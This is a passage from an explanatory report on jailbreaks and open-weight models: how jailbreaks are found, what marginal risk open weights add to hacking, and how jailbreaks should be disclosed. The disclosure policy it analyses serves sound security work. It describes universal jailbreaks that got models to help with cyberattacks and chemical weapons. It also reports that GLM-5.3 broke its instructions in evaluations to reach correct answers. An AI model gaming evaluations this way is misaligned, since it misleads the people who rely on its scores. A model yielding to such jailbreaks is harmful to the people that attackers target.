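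O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for removing precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. A model can't easily infer how a particular virus mutated in an experiment if its training data doesn't describe the experiment. Filtering seems to do less to prevent general tendencies, such as rudeness or helping with crimes. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak, even after safety training.

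Exploiting software takes some factual knowledge, such as which flaws exist, but it also takes skill at reading code, forming a theory about what will go wrong, testing it and trying again. A model learns these skills from ordinary programming. Moonshot kept the general coding tasks, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. A model that became that good at finding and fixing bugs probably also became better at exploiting them.

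The facts an attacker does need are often easy to supply. Moonshot's test gave the model the source code and a hint about the flaw, much as O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the relevant abstract. In both cases, the model mainly had to use information it was given, and filtering training data does little to prevent that.

Hacking skills are also easier to restore to a model than biological ones. A computer can check automatically whether an exploit worked, so an attacker can generate practice tasks and rewards without hiring experts. Checking advice about growing a virus may take a specialist or a laboratory. Even so, gpt-oss barely improved when OpenAI trained it on automatically graded hacking challenges, but that model struggled with basic tasks as an agent, and newer open models are much better at them.

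Finally, removing more knowledge from a model would hurt ordinary users more in programming than in biology. Most people never need detailed virology from a chatbot, although the specialists who do would lose a lot. Almost every programmer needs help finding bugs, and many of those bugs are security flaws. Anthropic's fix for the Amazon jailbreak also interfered with harmless coding, but the fix was a classifier, which Anthropic can adjust later. If Moonshot had removed enough programming knowledge to make K3.1 Pro bad at hacking, everyone who downloaded it would have had a worse programming tool, and a determined attacker might still have been able to retrain it to hack.

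## Do open weights make jailbreaks more harmful?

Jailbreaks are easier to find in open-weight models than in well-guarded hosted ones, and developers can't fix them in copies that people already have. But the harm they add also depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. If a free tool already provides equally good ransomware, another model that writes it adds little risk. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what other models and sources already allow, and people who disagree about open weights mostly disagree about how large that risk is.

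### How to judge what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for judging marginal risk, based on how computer security experts analyse threats. The table summarises its two worked examples.

| Step | Finding software flaws | Sexual images of real people, made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
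| Existing risk | Attackers already have free automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already make such images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, bug bounties, and defenders using the same tools | Platforms remove known images |
| Added risk from open models | No known case of successful malicious use | Non-experts can use models tuned to a specific person, and many have |
| Ease of new defences | Better models also help defenders | Hard, since the models can run on a phone |
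| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rates the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software vulnerabilities and considerable for creating non-consensual intimate images. It also checks seven earlier studies of misuse against its six-step framework for assessing risk and finds six of the studies incomplete. Those gaps don't make the studies wrong, but they help explain why experts were arguing about different questions. Someone who shows that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus has described a threat, but hasn't shown that the model adds anything to a web search.

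The low rating for hacking dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumptions in the last row. Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that better models wouldn't much shift the balance between attackers and defenders. These assumptions now need checking against much stronger models.

The answer also depends on whether publishing the weights is compared with publishing nothing or with offering the same model as a hosted service. The second comparison has to account for how well the hosted safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. Their method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it can't include dangers that nobody has thought of.

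### A worked comparison

A crude formula shows how the main factors combine:

added harm = N × b × g × t.

N is the number of people who try to misuse the model, and b is the chance that each of them gets a working bypass. The capability gain, g, is how much the model adds each month to what an attacker could already do. The last factor, t, is the number of months before the bypass stops working or attackers can get the same help elsewhere, whichever comes first. All the numbers below are invented.

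| | Closed, well guarded | Closed, poorly guarded | Open, ahead of other open models | Open, no better than existing tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who try (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a bypass (b) | 1% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Capability gain (g) | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Months of use (t) | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Added harm | 50 | 15,000 | 10,800 | 0 |

The leading open model adds 216 times as much harm as the well-guarded closed one, even though it gives each attacker only a fifth of the gain. That gain would have to fall from 2 to about 0.009 to bring the open model's total down to the closed model's 50. An open model therefore isn't safer just because it is somewhat weaker than the best closed model, since how easy the bypass is and how long it lasts far outweigh a moderate difference in ability.

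Only the gain can realistically be zero, in which case the release adds no harm, whatever the other factors are. If there is some gain, the other factors determine how much harm the release adds.

The poorly guarded closed model is the worst case. It is also a plausible one, since FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 cost $24.

The formula gives every model the same number of attackers, although some people can't afford the hardware to run a large open model and others would never risk using a company's service. It also treats a thousand small crimes as equal to one catastrophe a thousand times as bad, which may be wrong for biological weapons.

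### Why the harm could be greater

An attacker with an open-weight model can bypass its refusals cheaply, privately and permanently. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the privacy matters most. (GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai.) Criminal hacking is an economy, with brokers who sell access to networks, payment services and markets for tools. No single task limits most of this economy, so a private AI agent that helps with many tasks could change it more than one that excels at writing exploits. Saxe describes criminals managing teams of agents that break into a network, stay there and spread. If this is right, tests that measure only exploit writing will underestimate how much these models help criminals.

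Zhipu released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. Baptista and Chen report that the company said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Of these safeguards, only the training comes with the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but their result is much like FAR.AI's on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

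Open models are also cheap to run. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that each attempt to attack a simulated company network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. However, DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, and the estimates use developers' advertised prices, so real costs may differ.

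Finally, an open model that is harmless when released may become harmful later, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models' capabilities slightly, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance from them. Someone else may build better software for running the model as an agent, or train it further, as Moonshot did when it turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro.

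### Why the harm could be smaller

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the best-known statement of the other side. This open letter was published on 24 July, while Washington was debating a ban on open models. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because a developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but it argues that prohibition is the wrong response. It says that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks, and that open models let many separate teams find and fix flaws.

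The signatories also say that closed models aren't inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them, and outsiders may not be able to see when they fail. If society relies on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. The suspension of Fable 5 somewhat supports this point, because everyone who used it to repair software lost access for nearly three weeks.

Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were among the early signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August and described OpenAI as a later signer. The next day, Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google and Amazon. Anthropic was not on the list. The Chinese developers Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, whose models had caused much of the concern, were also absent, which is unsurprising for a letter about American leadership.

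Many of the letter's signatories have money at stake because they sell chips, host open models or build products on them, and Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questions their motives. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells access to closed models. A bigger weakness is that the letter includes no estimate of how much open models help defenders. The signatories also ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for a product that a company can withdraw, but thousands of people may have copied open weights before anyone demonstrates harm.

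Open weights have helped a defender at least once. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because ransomware crews can change tactics in a week, which is faster than hospitals can adapt. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has many skilled engineers, unlike most hospitals.

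### How Kimi K3 compared with closed models

If open models are much less capable than closed ones, they may add little to what attackers can do. British and American government testers examined this in two tests in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The score reflects how far a model gets, from triggering a flaw to taking full control. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table adds the exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

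| | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Network attack, average steps | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

K3 was clearly behind, though ahead of GLM-5.2, which had scored 24.4% on ExploitBench. That supports the letter's position, at least for July. But the testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary attacker can't do that, so in practice they choose between K3 with weak safeguards and a stronger model that may block the request or ban the account. For many attackers, K3 would be more useful.

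The single completed attack is harder to interpret. One success in ten tries is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. If K3's true rate is one in ten, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that had been put there deliberately. On a real network, the failed attempts might well alert someone.

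Within weeks, K3's result was no longer a good guide to what open models could do. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. On this measure, an open model had therefore taken about five months to match the model that Anthropic restricted in April.

One test isn't enough to show that the two models are equal. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 separately, and some of the model's multistage attacks succeeded. But *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in other evaluations the model broke its instructions to get the right answer, so scores that include such answers overstate its skill.

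### The length of the lag

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that was as good as today's best open one. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

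In hacking, the lag may be a little longer. AISI found in July that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two groups used different tests, so these figures don't show that the lag had started growing again.

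The lag also depends on the date it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of general ability when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. A ban on only American open weights would therefore have left the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro available to attackers.

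These estimates could make the lag look shorter than it is, for two reasons. Companies may have had equally good private models earlier, as Raschka points out. A fixed set of tests may also miss abilities that matter now. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to compare every generation of models on one set, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. Old tests that every good model passes can hide a real difference between the best ones.

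Still, most recent estimates fall between two and seven months. A prepared company can fix a list of known flaws in that time, but it is very little time for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years.

### What is known about real misuse

Public evidence of serious AI-assisted hacking comes largely from closed models. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports on the misuse of Claude, one about criminals using AI agents to hack and one about what Anthropic called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Anthropic's safeguards evidently didn't prevent this misuse, but its monitoring allowed the company to detect and describe it.

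The clearest misuse of open models is making sexual images. By early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could cite several incidents with identifiable victims. The models were image generators rather than chatbots, and users often needed no jailbreak, but the cases show that people misuse open weights on a large scale when the tools are easy to use and no company is monitoring their use.

There is less evidence about hacking. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and that this weakened the case for a ban. Later that month came a rush of critical software flaws that people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But a rise in disclosed flaws doesn't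 show that attacks increased, or which models people used to find the flaws.

The lack of known attacks is also weak evidence that there were none. A company can search its own records for misuse, but people investigating an attack that used a privately run model may find only the damage. Suppose companies detect half the serious misuse of their services, and investigators trace one in fifty attacks that used an open model. Ten known cases involving closed models and one involving an open model would then correspond to about 20 and 50 actual cases, respectively. These detection rates are made up, but the true rates surely differ in the same direction. A few months without a known attack should therefore reassure people only a little about GLM-5.3.

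### Why patching separates hacking from biology

Software flaws can be fixed, and a model that finds them for attackers can also find them for defenders. Anthropic deliberately used the lag before attackers had a similar model by giving Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during that time. Once users fix a vulnerability, attackers can no longer exploit it, however good the next open model is.

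This changes what "permanent" means in the worked comparison. Suppose patching halves the capability gain every three months, and no other tool catches up. The total gain over all future time is then

g × 3 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 4.3g,

so a bypass that works for ever does only as much harm as one that works at full strength for 4.3 months. Without patching, the gain over ten years would be 120g, about 28 times as much. The calculation is too kind to defenders if many machines never get updates, or if new software around the model makes it better at finding flaws.

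Patching can also help attackers. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before ordinary users receive the update, and the fix shows where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test for Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the number of Firefox users at over 200 million.

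The result is a problem for anyone who relies on the lag, because an attacker who reads the fix can use a model that is able to exploit the flaw but not to discover it. A head start helps defenders here only if they also deliver updates faster. The result also undermines the low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave to flaw-finding in 2024, though it comes from a controlled test rather than a documented crime.

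Biology has no equivalent of a software update, because vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute, and each protects against only one disease or a few. Disclosure also helps defenders less in biology than in software, where engineers can use a list of flaws to make repairs. Instructions for making a virus more dangerous don't by themselves protect anyone, although some researchers need related knowledge.

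Someone planning a biological attack faces obstacles that a hacker doesn't. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for such an attack. They suggest that information may not be the main barrier, and that stronger defences may lie at later stages. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The studies used models that are now far out of date, so they are better evidence about the barriers than about how much today's models could help an attacker.

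The lag in hacking can't supply this missing evidence, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities. The best evidence described so far is OpenAI's 2025 attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous, which left the model below the company's threshold for meaningfully helping novices. The case for withholding an open model would be much stronger if it crossed that threshold than if it had equally impressive hacking skills.

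### Where the two sides really differ

Much of the dispute is about how far open-weight models will lag behind closed ones. If the lag were two years, attackers would mostly get abilities that defenders had long since prepared for, whereas publishing weights after only two months would come close to releasing the current frontier without its safeguards. Measured lags are closer to two months than to two years, but they are averages from a single year, and one unusually strong open release or one restricted closed model can change them a lot.

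A lag protects people only if defenders use it. The 10,000 vulnerabilities suggest that well-funded teams with early access do. Zhipu argues that open-source developers and small security teams shouldn't have to depend on a few closed providers for such tools. This is a fair criticism of a head start that only selected organisations get, but giving everyone the tool at once removes the head start. Giving many more defenders early access before an open release would partly address both objections, though the developer would have to decide whom to trust.

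The hardest disagreement is about whether crossing a dangerous threshold is permanent. For sexual images, the world has probably already crossed it for good. People already have the models on their own devices, so the first releases did the lasting damage and withholding the next one would achieve little. In hacking, patching can reduce the danger again. If biology is more like sexual images, the first open model to give novices real help would carry nearly all the marginal risk, and every later one would add almost none.

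The first company to release a model may be tempted to reason the same way. If it expects a rival to publish an equally capable model in a month, it can count only one month of added risk as its own. The rival can make the same calculation, and together they can cross the threshold even though neither thinks it added much risk. Kapoor and colleagues list coordination between companies among the problems their method doesn't solve.

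## Should jailbreaks be published?

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell and how much to reveal. For ordinary software, security researchers follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to those who can fix it, set a deadline, typically a few months away, and then publish. The delay lets users install a fix before attackers learn the details, and the deadline gives the software's maker a reason to act.

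The security firm Calif followed this practice after using GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Calif told PHP's maintainers on 11 August 2026, and they released a fix 71 days later. In the meantime, companies such as Cloudflare helped prepare protections, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

Secrecy broke down shortly before the fix was generally available. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) reports that the flaws' catalogue numbers leaked on 20 October. Calif then posted a demonstration video by mistake, and a software distributor shipped the fix hours early. But the fix was ready, and everyone could install it the next day.

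### Five kinds of disclosure

People who disagree about publishing jailbreaks are often talking about different acts.

| Kind of disclosure | What it is good for | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that a jailbreak exists | Warns users and officials | Very little |
| Giving success rates | Lets buyers compare models | A hint about which model to try |
| Describing the type of weakness | Lets researchers study it and other developers look for it | A place to start |
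| Publishing the working method | Lets anyone check the claim | A jailbreak to copy |
| Reporting privately to a developer or government | Lets someone fix it | Nothing, unless the report leaks |

Researchers can disclose a lot about a jailbreak without revealing the method. On 30 April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Its statement, which *The Fix Was In* quotes, said that the jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. This gave customers a rough idea of how much protection they had without giving attackers anything to copy.

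A statement like this is useful only if people trust whoever makes it. The institute has a long record of testing these systems, and OpenAI could check the finding. An anonymous account making the same claim on social media has to offer other evidence.

### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so the finder may have many developers to tell. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one jailbreak that worked on eight companies' products and another that worked on seven, with almost the same wording each time. The centre gave most of the companies 50 days' notice before publishing on 25 April, but gave Meta 38 days and X only 17.

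The centre wrote that various companies had changed their services in response, but it published a statement from only one, DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture, and is listed as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak. Customers couldn't tell from the advisory which products were still vulnerable, although providing that information is one of the main purposes of a software advisory.

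Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each company that knows a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten companies and 55% with 40. When a jailbreak affects many companies, one coordinator should therefore tell them all on the same day and set a short deadline.

The deadline matters more for jailbreaks than for software because it is hard to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed. Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. Its new classifier stops nearly every use of the technique in Amazon's report, but a variation might get past it. If researchers have to wait for a complete fix, a company can always say it hasn't finished. A set date avoids this, but a few changes may still be enough to make the original prompt work again, so it makes sense to publish the finding on that date and keep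 the prompt private.

Google argues against running a jailbreak disclosure programme on the grounds that jailbreaks are hard to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples. Slow fixes would still be a poor reason to refuse reports, since the developer can't start work on a weakness it doesn't know about.

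Secrecy also stops helping once attackers find the same jailbreak themselves. If they do so once every two months on average, at random times, there is about a 78% chance that at least one of them has it after three months. Hints can help attackers find it much sooner. Moussouris recounts that after a researcher mentioned an upcoming disclosure of PHP flaws, a team at the security company Chainguard used a frontier model to find the same flaws that night.

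Announcing that a jailbreak exists gives attackers a much weaker hint than Chainguard's team had. The team knew which program to search, whereas attackers who hear that a model has a universal jailbreak learn only what most of them already assume. The type of weakness is a more useful clue, so it is worth withholding until developers have had time to respond.

The value of keeping a jailbreak secret depends on the model. Universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 are so easy to find that keeping one more secret protects almost nobody. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks of Fable 5, so a published one would save an attacker a lot of work. Publishing a method therefore does the most harm to the companies with the best safeguards, while those with the worst are the most embarrassed by published success rates.

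Weights that people have already downloaded are harder to fit into the software model, and the closest parallel is a hardware flaw. *Apple users told to watch out for 'unpatchable' iPhone security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June 2026 a physical flaw that Apple can't repair with an update. *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026) reports that a judge later ordered the exploit taken offline, in a lawsuit that accused a researcher of stealing trade secrets. Such an order can remove a web page but not the copies that people have saved. Phones at least wear out and their owners buy new ones, whereas weights don't wear out.

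If developers can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, there is no point in waiting for a patch before publishing a jailbreak. A delay is still useful if it gives hosting companies time to add classifiers. Publication may also do less harm than it seems to, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. The main exception is a jailbreak that also works on closed models, whose developers can still block it.

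### The technique Pliny withheld

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of one of the best-known jailbreakers. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny said they had started only nine months earlier, with no previous experience. On 24 July 2026, Pliny announced a technique said to work on all leading models but didn't release it, citing fear of "more model bans".

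No developer or independent tester appears to have publicly confirmed the claim since then, and it is unclear whether any developer received the technique privately.

The claim is plausible because the UK AI Security Institute regularly broke GPT-5.6. But Pliny and the developers may define a jailbreak differently. Pliny made the disputed June claim about Fable 5, and Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method had overcome only the model's refusals, not its classifiers. The July technique could also get past every model's refusal training but fail against the best classifiers. Outsiders can't tell whether it does without seeing the method or hearing from a trusted tester who has.

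Pliny's fear of bans was reasonable, coming six weeks after the order against Fable 5. Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

It's less clear that withholding the method would help. Nobody had published Amazon's method when officials acted against Fable 5. The UK institute had announced a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April, but that model stayed available. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that keeping a method secret does little to prevent a political overreaction.

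A bare announcement may even make one more likely. Officials hear that every leading model is broken, and nobody can show them that the finding is minor. Someone with Pliny's worry would do better to let an independent tester check the technique and publish how much harmful help it gives.

### What publication can achieve

The best argument for publishing is that some developers ignore private reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted screenshots as evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

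Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from responding, because a record that they knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. An understaffed safety team would also explain the silence. In either case, a company has more reason to respond if it expects the public to hear about its inaction.

Published results also let other researchers check a claim, provided they include more than a success rate. A researcher can publish the grader, the number of tries and the kinds of request without printing the prompt that worked, and can give the prompt to another team that wants to repeat the test. Sharing prompts this way is slower than publishing them and may exclude people without the right contacts.

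Buyers need less detail than scientists. Gleave says in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution that people put enormous effort into measuring what models can do, and almost none into measuring whether their safeguards work. A bank choosing between two models can use a comparison like FAR.AI's without seeing an attack. Criminals can also use such comparisons to choose which model to try, but they probably learn little from them, since trying a few models is easy.

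The case for restraint is strongest for working methods, because people can copy them without understanding them. Gleave cites researchers at Cambridge who found that the terrorist group Boko Haram had used language models to troubleshoot explosives, and that its cells trained one another in jailbreaking. This shows that dangerous people pass useful techniques on, though not that they learned them from published research.

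Publishing a jailbreak can also raise its rating on Anthropic's draft severity scale, because publication increases its discoverability score even if the technique itself is unchanged.

A reasonable default is for whoever finds a jailbreak to tell all affected developers privately, then publish its existence and success rates after a short, fixed period. They can disclose the type of weakness later, once developers have had a fair chance to respond. They should share the working method only with people who need it to test or repair a model, unless it is already circulating, because secrecy then mostly keeps it from defenders. If a company ignores the report, the finder can publish that fact and still withhold the prompt.

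Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar. They would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a deadline passes. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak before then.

### Where to send a report

Most companies' rules are very different from that. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons, through an invitation-only bounty programme. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute later welcomed such programmes from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The table shows the main routes that Barton-Cooper and Gleave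 found in August 2026.

| Company and route | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber programme | Anyone | Unpaid; publication allowed once timing is agreed |
| OpenAI, weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | Confidentiality covers all findings and communications |
| Google, feedback inside the product | Any user | No way to describe the method or track the report |
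| SpaceXAI, safety email address | Anyone | No stated process |
| Meta | Nobody | Jailbreaks are outside its disclosure programme |

The strict agreements are a particular problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. A tester who reports it through Anthropic's weapons bounty may not be free to warn OpenAI, and vice versa. Companies can share what they learn through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much they share. Developers have discussed such sharing for years. In an early statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic said it was piloting a process for disclosing risks with other AI labs.

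The Fable 5 programme is much closer to coordinated disclosure. Anthropic runs it on HackerOne, a site where companies receive reports of security flaws. Participants don't sign a confidentiality agreement and are explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic said it would have a team watching its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the better terms to the pressure on Anthropic after the June order, and point out that it hasn't offered the same terms for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

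There is a reasonable case for stricter disclosure rules for biological jailbreaks, because a leaked one could do harm that a later fix can't undo. That justifies keeping the prompt and the model's answers confidential, but not forbidding a tester to say, a year after the fix, that the jailbreak existed.

Even Anthropic's general bug-bounty policy lets the company decide how long researchers wait to publish, unless it also commits to a date. In the policy, Anthropic says that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to mention even the existence of a flaw until they have its written confirmation.

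A report to Anthropic may also reach the government. As part of the settlement that brought Fable 5 back, the company promised to notify officials about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing. This should give officials better evidence than a phone call when they judge a finding. It might also discourage reports from people who, like Pliny, worry about what officials will do.

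### Protection for people who test in good faith

Testing for jailbreaks usually breaks a company's usage rules, because the tester has to ask for harmful content. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people who test honestly and report what they find. Companies commonly offer this to people who look for ordinary security flaws, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not cover jailbreaks if the company's security programme excludes them. A tester could then lose their account or face legal action, even if they reported what they found.

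A group of researchers at MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other institutions first argued that good-faith AI testing deserves legal protection, then worked out how outsiders should report flaws. The group's *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Nine of the systems allowed public disclosure, but only three accepted anonymous reports. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know which options existed.

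A company's promise can't bind a prosecutor, and in some cases the evidence itself is illegal. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a model that produces sexual images of children. A tester may commit a crime just by keeping the output or sending it to the developer. Their reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, screens for this at the start and directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material.

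For other flaws, the tool produces a single report that the finder can send to many developers, coordinators and databases. Without it, reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. When they released the tool in July, it was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

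Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would also grade each jailbreak, set the deadline and pay the finder. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) had proposed a related body to pass evidence of dangerous AI abilities to people who could prepare defences. A clearinghouse would take over decisions that testers are badly placed to make alone, but its collection of unpatched jailbreaks would be an obvious target for thieves. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not storing reports centrally.

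### Who hears about a flaw in an open-weight model?

A jailbreak report about Fable 5 has an obvious recipient, but one about an open-weight model may need to reach many parties, because the model may run on a dozen companies' servers and thousands of private machines, and in modified versions under other names. The original developer can improve the next version, but the hosting companies are the ones that can add a classifier within days. Hugging Face, where many people download weights, could put a warning on the model's page. Anyone who has published a modified version would need to test it separately, because fine-tuning may have weakened or removed the original refusals.

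No existing system seems to reach all these people. Hugging Face helped develop FLARE-AI, so the tool may eventually cover part of the chain, but Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning for future work. Even if a coordinator had a complete list of hosts, telling 40 of them privately would make a leak quite likely, and telling only the largest few would leave customers of the others unprotected.

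A sensible compromise would be to give the largest hosts a few weeks' notice and then publish a general warning that names the affected versions and the harmful subjects involved, but not the prompt. The coordinator could also offer hosts a classifier trained to block the jailbreak. Publishing the classifier openly would let attackers practise evading it on their own machines, so hosts would have to request it privately, and those that care least about misuse would probably never ask.

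## How have disclosed jailbreaks affected open-weight releases?

There appears to be no documented case of a developer delaying, narrowing or cancelling an open-weight release because someone disclosed a jailbreak. Developers have held releases back over more general safety concerns, sometimes just after outsiders broke their models' safeguards. Those disclosures may have influenced the decisions, but this is hard to show. The best evidence is a developer's own account of its reasons, though it may be incomplete. Timing is much weaker evidence, and a commentator's opinion is weaker still.

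### OpenAI postpones gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to release an open-weight language model in June 2025, its first since GPT-2. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025), Altman delayed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", which doesn't sound like a safety problem.

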